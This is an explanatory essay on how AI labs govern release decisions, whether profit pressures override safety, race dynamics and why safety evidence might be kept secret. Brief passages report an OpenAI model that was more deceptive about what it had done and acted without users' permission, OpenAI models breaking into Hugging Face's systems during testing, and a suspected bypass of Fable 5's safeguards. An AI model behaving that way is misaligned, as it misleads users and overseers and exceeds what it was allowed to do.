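# Corporate governance of AI labs: do profit incentives override safety decisions, and why might safety evidence be kept secret?

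## Who decides whether an AI model is safe to release?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe to release. The best-known labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Before a lab offers a new model to the public, its staff test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems. The lab then judges whether the results, and the safeguards staff built in response, are good enough. It bases this judgement on its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. California and the European Union now expect large developers to have such a framework, but the developers still write most of the thresholds and apply them.

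Corporate governance is the set of rules for who in a company can make which decisions and who can overrule them. It matters here because AI labs depend on investors and revenue, and the people who judge a model's safety often depend for their jobs on someone who benefits from its release.

### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

Shareholders own a company. They vote, usually in proportion to their shares, on who sits on the board and on a few large matters such as a merger. They do not vote on products. The board of directors has legal authority over the company and can appoint and dismiss its chief executive. The chief executive runs the business from day to day, including budgets, hiring and launch dates.

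The chief executive or a deputy therefore normally decides whether to release a model. Directors who object can overrule or replace the chief executive, and shareholders who object can sell their shares or wait to vote for other directors. But most directors work part-time and know mainly what executives tell them, so even a board with full formal powers may never learn that it has a reason to use them.

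Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its owners or, in a nonprofit, for its mission. Care means, roughly, that they inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty means that they do not put their own interests first. Their duty when safety costs money depends on the company's legal form. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that in an ordinary US corporation, especially one registered in Delaware, the prevailing norm puts shareholders' financial returns ahead of safety where the two conflict. But under the business judgment rule, courts leave directors wide discretion over decisions they make in good faith, and a director who wants to delay a risky model can usually argue that a disaster would ruin the shareholders too. The law seldom forces a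 board to release a model, and boards face much stronger pressure to do so from pay, share prices and habit.

A nonprofit has no shareholders. It may earn a surplus but must spend it on its mission, and its directors often choose their own successors. The directors therefore do not answer to investors, but the nonprofit cannot sell shares to pay for computing power, and it has no owners who could vote out a board that neglects the mission.

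A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The directors need not put the public benefit first, and shareholders elect them unless the company arranges otherwise. McDonnell and Rozenshtein doubt that PBC status alone achieves much, since a company can use the public benefit as a pretext and pursue profit as before. They put more weight on who chooses the directors.

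OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed who controls the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public*, by the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker (2026), describes the two arrangements as of November 2026. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of OpenAI's business and controls its entire board. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, controls a majority of the board seats. The other large developers have kept the ordinary corporate structure, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

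| Company | Legal form | Who elects the board |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director |
| Anthropic | PBC with publicly traded shares | The LTBT chooses four of seven directors; shareholders choose three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit business | Shareholders of Google's parent, Alphabet |
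| Meta | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Ordinary for-profit corporation | Shareholders |

An AI company can change its legal form fairly easily. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a benefit corporation in Nevada in April 2023 and dropped the status in May 2024 without announcing it. A year later, it still described itself in court as a benefit corporation.

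The table also does not show who approves a given model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed about Anthropic's share prospectus, had not seen any explicit rule that such a decision must go to the board. One has to look at a lab's internal procedure to find out who decides.

### From test results to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two risk thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research itself. A model at the "High" level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. If a model could open an unprecedented route to such harm, it reaches the "Critical" level and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands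 of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It handles lesser harms under other policies.

OpenAI's procedure begins with automated tests, and for each test it has decided in advance which score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and they give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get the same. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since people keep finding better ways to draw them out. Safety information can therefore be missing before anyone has a motive to hide it, because a danger that nobody thought to test for produces no result to report.

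Staff then compile the scores, with any observations they consider noteworthy, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The panel weighs the evidence as a whole, not just the scores. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for slower and more expensive work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the panel also reads a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm might occur, which measures are meant to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel may then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards. Its chair makes any final decision the panel needs, so the panel can pass on a single recommendation even when its members disagree.

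At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. A panel advises on the decision, but company leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the panel, which in OpenAI's wording has no ability to "filibuster". OpenAI promises to record the panel's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major deployments, but it makes no equally explicit promise to record internally why a chief executive rejected the panel's advice.

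OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations in California and Europe, closes part of this gap. It commits OpenAI to recording why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions that justification might fail. Such a record is valuable, but a written justification for a release need not include the case against it.

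The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, sits above the chief executive and can require safeguards or halt a release. Under the 2025 procedure, it can review a decision and demand reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decision. The procedure does not require the committee to examine every launch. Before a tester's concern reaches the committee, it passes through a report, a panel, a chair and an executive, and it may be shortened or left out at any stage.

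The public is the last to be informed, mainly through the system card, the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses, for instance to protect intellectual property or safety. Its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the panel's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

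OpenAI applied this procedure to GPT-6 Astra in 2026. In August the company announced that early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it began giving selected customers access, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported. On the same day it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

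Within a month of that launch, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and that it carried out tasks without asking the user's permission. Altman described the cancellation as normal business, saying the model would not have been good for users. The decision is to OpenAI's credit, but it is weak evidence of how the company behaves when safety conflicts with revenue, because a model that misleads its users is a poor product as well as an unsafe one.

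Some safety decisions now come before release. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing them. A model can evidently do damage before anyone has approved it for sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to customers. The advisory panel "may" review the conclusions, and the SSC may oversee them, so it is again unclear how many of these decisions either body sees.

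### What counts as an override

An override occurs when a company departs from its own safety criteria or its safety staff's recommendations because of revenue, speed, valuation or a leader's preference. This definition is deliberately narrow, so a release can be unwise, or fail a stricter standard that outsiders would have set, without counting as an override.

To show that a company overrode its safety criteria or its safety staff's advice, one needs to know what these were on the day of the decision and what the company then did. One also needs documented evidence, such as an email, board minutes or sworn testimony, that the company departed from them because of money, haste or somebody's wish to launch. General accusations are not enough. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead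 of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if a court agreed, one would still have to show that this culture changed a particular decision.

Companies rewrite their release criteria, so it matters which version a launch is judged against. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", and would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar. The actual clause is stricter, and lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it has confirmed the rival's release, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change publicly and stays more protective than the rival. Still, a launch that complied with the new framework might have broken the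 old one. Changing the rules before a launch is not an override as defined here, unless the company's safety staff had called for keeping them. It may have the same motive, though, so the reasons for the change should be questioned in the same way.

Astra shows how much one would have to know to conclude that profit overrode safety. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some, but not all, of the work on Astra. It called its finding preliminary and, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, was rewriting the framework at the time. Whether it broke its own rule depends on when it settled the Critical standard, which work continued before then, and how the advisory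 panel judged the safeguards. Even a breach would not prove that profit was the motive, since the work might have continued for reasons unrelated to revenue or competition.

Motive is usually the hardest part to establish, partly because companies keep their records private. A chief executive may read the same report as the panel and honestly conclude that the risk is smaller, which is a disagreement about evidence. It becomes an override if the executive accepts the panel's view of the risk but launches anyway to meet a sales target, or wants the launch and looks for a reading of the evidence that allows it. In all three cases, outsiders see only that the panel advised waiting and the company went ahead.

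For similar reasons, a fast release proves little by itself. Automated tests take less time than studies with human experts, and OpenAI adopted them partly to keep up with more frequent launches. Many new models are variants of older ones, and OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it already has. Staff can also start safety work early. OpenAI released Astra only two days after designating it Critical, but it had begun to tighten security during development and had warned weeks before that the model might reach that level. The two days between the announcements therefore don't show how long testing took. A slow release doesn't prove care either, since a company short of computing power may delay a model it has hardly examined.

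A fast release is evidence that a company skipped or shortened safety testing only when there is a specific requirement or request to compare it with. If a company's framework calls for a six-week laboratory study and the company launches after two weeks, it has skipped the study or cut it short. If testers ask in writing for another month and a manager refuses because a competitor is about to launch, the refusal also shows why the company didn't wait.

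## Why might a profit-seeking company spend too little on safety?

A company's managers can judge a release honestly and still choose less safety than the public would want, because the company would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. The rest is an externality, meaning harm to people who had no part in the decision and aren't compensated.

### The cost that falls on others

In an invented example, a lab has finished a model and could spend two more months on safety work. The delay would cost the lab $2 billion, and the work would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would cost society $500 billion, of which the lab could pay at most $20 billion before it ran out of money.

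The delay lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth $5 billion to society (1% of the $500 billion in harm), well above the $2 billion cost of the delay. But the lab can pay only $20 billion, so the delay is worth 1% of that to it, or $0.2 billion, and it releases early even if everyone reads the test results correctly. The lab would have a financial reason to wait only if it stood to lose at least $200 billion in the disaster, ten times what it can pay.

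Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims fully, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains. A court can order such a company to pay $500 billion, but the victims will not get the full amount.

The example leaves out the people who would benefit from getting the model two months sooner. If they would gain $4 billion beyond what they pay for it, the delay costs society $6 billion and provides only $5 billion in safety benefits, so the early release is right. Some delays are therefore wasteful, but a lab cannot tell which ones from its own profits. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) list this gap between developers' incentives and the public interest among the assumptions behind their proposals for regulation. They also assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, which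 leaves a regulator dependent on the companies it has reason to distrust.

### How a race lowers safety

A lab that delays a release loses some sales, and if it has competitors, it may also lose its lead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this problem, and economists who study AI competition still start from it.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between zero and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability, because only the first AI counts.

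A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things happen:

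- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. This costs it ε/n.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss, so each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if that number is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%.

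The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, which means that a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest capability to the highest, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
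| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make matters worse. More surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities does too. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take only as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows, and with five teams that lead is usually small.

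More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The model behind these percentages assumes that the first team takes the whole prize, that safety always slows a team down, and that no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team, so the percentages are not forecasts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. That is reasonable for a catastrophe nobody escapes, but a smaller disaster would mostly hurt the lab that caused it, and labs would then have less reason to neglect safety than the model implies.

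The teams also choose only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) drops this assumption and lets firms compete over time while research creates a danger for all of them. In a related model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither can check that the other has slowed down. So openness about capabilities may make a long race safer, even though it makes a one-off race more dangerous. Neither result is a reason to hide evidence that a product is unsafe, because the information shared in both models is about rivals' progress.

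The winner-takes-all assumption looks doubtful for the AI market so far. OpenAI launched ChatGPT first, yet spent much of 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding tools. But the labs may expect the leader to become impossible to catch at some point. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the share prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to automate its own research. The argument also works if the winner does not take everything. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) assumes only that the first company gets the largest reward, as with a patent. Speed is then worth more than it would be without rivals, so each company moves some of its effort from safety to speed.

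### Computing bills, investors and shares

How much a delay costs a real lab depends partly on what the lab owes. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It must pay much of this whether or not customers come, while its customers mostly pay for what they use. When the total was $518 billion, about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which cited a confidential draft of the prospectus. Anthropic warns that slower growth could leave it short of cash, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes.

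Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals alone will cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. The company has to keep growing quickly to pay for computers it has already ordered.

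One of Anthropic's financing deals also becomes more expensive if its revenue falls short. Anthropic may pay for equipment from the chip company Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt that the holder can turn into shares. The interest rate is 9%, rising to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune report. On the full amount, the increase would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

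OpenAI is under more immediate pressure. It has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, and in November 2026 its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). The report's sources blamed the shortfall largely on the weak reception of one model, GPT-6.2. The company is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

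OpenAI needs new money, and investors have become harder to persuade. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If one disappointing model can do this much damage, executives will find it hard to decide the next launch date on safety alone.

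However, neither company would go bankrupt over a two-month delay. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, and Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public. For now, the pressure concerns growth targets, valuations and the terms of the next deal. It would threaten the companies' survival only if revenue stayed well below their computing bills for years.

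Employees paid in shares also face this pressure. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and most existing shareholders had to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Delaying a major model during those months may lower the value of an engineer's own savings, which gives her a reason not to argue for it. She would lose money in a disaster too, but that might come after she has sold, while a disappointing launch affects the share price at once. The founders' motives are also mixed. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, and they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their holdings, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

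Two of the companies that develop leading models went public in 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November. Anthropic's new shareholders cannot order it to release a model, but if many of them sell, the share price falls, and it becomes more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow product releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models.

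Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew the opposite conclusion from the listing. On the first day of trading, he promised that the company would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would not bend to business pressure, and he said that its stronger finances strengthened this resolve, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He has a point, since a company with ample cash can better afford to wait. But the promise was easy to make that day, and its worth will depend on whether Anthropic keeps it when a delay is expensive.

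### Leaders who do not want the money

The same calculation can lead to an early release even when the person in charge has no interest in profit. Suppose the chief executive in the invented example counts the full $500 billion of damage but believes that two more months would lower the risk only from 2% to 1.8%. The delay is then worth $1 billion, which is less than it costs, so she launches. If she is wrong and the delay would have removed a full percentage point, her decision costs society $3 billion on average. Since several labs are making such judgements about similar models, the most optimistic leader will tend to launch first, and the others must then decide whether to follow.

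*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. He can consistently believe this and run an AI company, because his decision depends on how much his own company changes the total risk, and he could believe that it lowers it.

That belief usually rests on a comparison with rivals. Suppose a lab's model would carry a 2% risk of disaster if released now and a 1% risk if released in two months. Suppose also that waiting would give a careless competitor an even chance of taking the lead with a model that carries a 5% risk. The average risk from waiting is then 3% (half of 5% plus half of 1%), so a leader who cares only about preventing a disaster would release now.

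This reasoning is valid, but it needs two premises that are easy to get wrong. The first is that an early release will stop the competitor. A company that has lost a two-month lead will often release its own model anyway, and the public then bears both risks. The second is that the competitor is the more careless of the two. Leaders at both labs may believe this about each other, and they cannot both be right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a two-player race and uses the name "Saviour's Trap" for a situation of this kind, in which players who differ in how safely they would build the technology have an extra reason to build it first.

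A nonprofit's leader could reason in the same way, so removing the shareholders would not remove the problem. A rule that bound every lab would help more, because a lab that waited would no longer give a rival the lead. Some labs have called for such rules. Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to pause, and Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that it will accept most of the proposed measures for slowing AI development only if the whole industry does. If a rival pulled ahead, that position would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary.

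### When safety pays

Many safety measures don't require a company to give up profit, because customers want them. Amodei has argued that businesses prefer models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Business customers matter a great deal to Anthropic. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with it, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports. If a coding assistant deletes customers' files or leaks their data, they notice quickly, know which company sold it to them, and can switch to another. Such failures are also common enough for the lab to measure whether a safeguard works. The market therefore probably gives a lab good reason to spend on preventing harms that are frequent and traceable.

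The safety research that AI companies publish is consistent with their favouring work that improves their products. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, was about making better use of human feedback in training, a technique that researchers first developed for safety and that also makes chatbots more helpful. Only one paper built small examples of misbehaving AI to test safety methods on, and none dealt with dangers from several AI systems interacting. Delaney, Guest and Williams did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to work on either. Their count stops in mid-2024 and leaves out unpublished work, so it is only a rough guide to what the labs do now.

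Concern for its reputation can restrain a lab only if outsiders find out what it did. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two developers who share a market in proportion to their speed. A careless developer who is found out earns nothing in that round. Suppose a developer can double its speed by skipping precautions while its rival remains careful. Its share rises from one half to two thirds, so, leaving aside the cost of the precautions and of any disaster, carelessness is more profitable if the chance of discovery is below 25%. A lab that can keep its safety evidence secret can reduce that chance.

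Labs also share a reputation to some extent. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Each lab therefore has a reason to want the others to be careful. But a careful lab may also suffer for a careless one's mistake, which reduces the benefit of its own care.

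The best reason to doubt that the externality argument fully applies to today's labs is their high valuations. Anthropic's offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). If the disaster in the invented example wiped out a company of that value, reducing its probability by one percentage point would be worth $15 billion to shareholders, so they would be willing to pay $2 billion for the delay.

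Shareholders cannot lose more than the whole company, however bad the disaster is. Suppose a $1.5 trillion company could spend $2 billion on a delay that lowers the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay is worth $50 billion to society but only $1.5 billion to the shareholders, so they would refuse to pay for it. Shareholders must also believe in the danger before they will pay to reduce it, and they learn little about rare events from experience. A lab that runs a 1% risk of disaster each year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and by then its precautions may look like a waste of money.

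Liability has the same limit, because a court cannot collect more than a company has. When damages fall below that limit, liability can work well. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough safety records also serve a company's commercial interests, since they reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure. For damages above the limit, the usual remedy is compulsory insurance. A company that could never pay the damages, known as "judgment-proof", has no reason to insure itself against them. But if the law requires cover, the insurer charges more for a riskier product, so the company pays for the risk in advance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites studies of environmental damage which found that companies take more risks when they are judgment-proof, and that compulsory insurance can help.

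In the invented example, a policy covering the full $500 billion would cost at least $10 billion at a 2% risk and $5 billion at 1%. The lab would delay release to save $5 billion in premiums. If insurers covered only $50 billion, the saving would shrink to $0.5 billion and the lab would release early. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers would also have to price the policy without any record of past AI disasters.

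## Why might a company keep safety evidence secret?

Insurers, customers and regulators can respond only to dangers they know about, and a lab usually knows more about its models than any of them. It may have good reasons not to publish everything, because some secrecy protects the public. Other secrecy protects only the company, and some protects both, which makes it easy for a company to cite public safety when its real motive is to protect itself.

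### Secrecy that protects the public

A detailed report of a danger can show an attacker how to cause it. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, when their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks, shops and messaging services depend on cryptography to scramble data so that only the intended recipient can read it. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat, and that the remedy is a newer set of standards that can withstand quantum computers and does not share the flaws. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

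The public got most of what it needed, because an organisation can replace its old cryptography without knowing how the attack works. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, considers such careful disclosure essential when defenders need time to respond, and objects only to slowing the research itself, since others may make the same discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

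Anthropic's earlier conduct fits this explanation. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so attackers had nothing to gain from their publication, unlike the findings Anthropic held back. But both discoveries also make the company's models look capable, so publishing them is only weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an embarrassing result.

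The missing dates are harder to judge. The dates might help an attacker estimate how much work the discovery took. They would also show how long the companies knew before the public did, and what Anthropic knew when it sold shares in November. The companies say that they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the US government about what to disclose and when.

A government may ask for secrecy. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs and the Trump administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The administration asked the labs to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the labs did so. Khaleej Times (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, interprets the joint statement as a sign that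 the tests continue.

VandeHei also reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He could not establish why officials keep this quiet. A government request for secrecy therefore does not prove that secrecy serves the public, especially when the request comes from an agency that could use an unpublished weakness for spying. In this case the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies expected, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weakness for its own use.

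Even justified secrecy has drawbacks. Mowshowitz, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces the rumours to 25 November, a week before the NSA's warning. During that week, Anthropic published separate, theoretical work on cryptography. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe how the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

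Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allows the company to redact its risk reports to protect individuals' privacy. If a report describes how someone misused a model, for example, Anthropic can remove the person's name and messages. It would rarely need to remove the fact that a safeguard failed, or how often it did.

### Secrecy that protects the company

Publishing evidence of danger can cost a lab money even if it harms nobody else. The following cases show why a lab might want to hide such evidence, but they don't show that any of these labs did.

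The most obvious reason is that the evidence could be used against the company in a lawsuit. In California's suit against OpenAI, a tester's memo asking for more time would help the state argue that the company put growth before safety.

Regulators can hurt a lab faster than courts can. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched a model called Fable 5, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using it and the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended access to both models, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. The government apparently believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Lawfare reports that the warning came from Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. Anthropic replied that it had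 received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw, and that other companies' models could do the same things. Whoever was right, a lab that discovers such a flaw in its own model now knows that it could lose its best product within days of reporting it.

Reputation and share price are closely linked. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound and growing, and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A bad test result could undermine both efforts, because a model that needs more safeguards may also reach fewer customers.

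Staff who see discouraging safety evidence may also leave. Khaleej Times reports that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was paying too little attention to risk. A lab whose engineers can easily find work elsewhere has reason to share such evidence with only a few people, even though its other engineers might know how to fix the problem.

### Reasons that do both

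A description of how a lab trained its model could help a competitor or help a hostile state build something dangerous, so trade secrecy is sometimes a safety measure. Under Anthropic's policy, even outside reviewers must keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. But a lab can usually publish a test result without such details. For example, it could report that a model helped testers plan an attack in six trials out of ten without describing how the model was trained.

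Competition law gives labs a reason not to share information with each other. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers who exchanged safety research directly would risk breaking antitrust law, and that a government or private body should therefore act as an intermediary. This risk comes from sharing information with rivals, so it is a poor reason for keeping a test result from a regulator.

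US securities rules give a company reasons both to withhold safety evidence and to disclose it. They restrict how a company may promote itself before it first sells shares to the public, so its lawyers tend to advise saying little. But they also make the company liable if its prospectus leaves out an important risk. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating while it was preparing to list, so a planned listing evidently does not force a lab to withhold bad news.

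Anthropic's policy lists several reasons for keeping information secret, including privacy, legal obligations (such as export controls, national security restrictions and contracts), intellectual property, and the risk that someone could exploit the information to cause harm. The list is explicitly incomplete, and "confidential business information" could cover a great deal. Avoiding embarrassment is not on the list, but the wording does not clearly rule it out.

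Several other provisions make the policy harder to abuse. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Anthropic must also get an outside review if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their opinion of the redactions. For less capable models, Anthropic can redact heavily without an outside review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

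### What buyers can infer from silence

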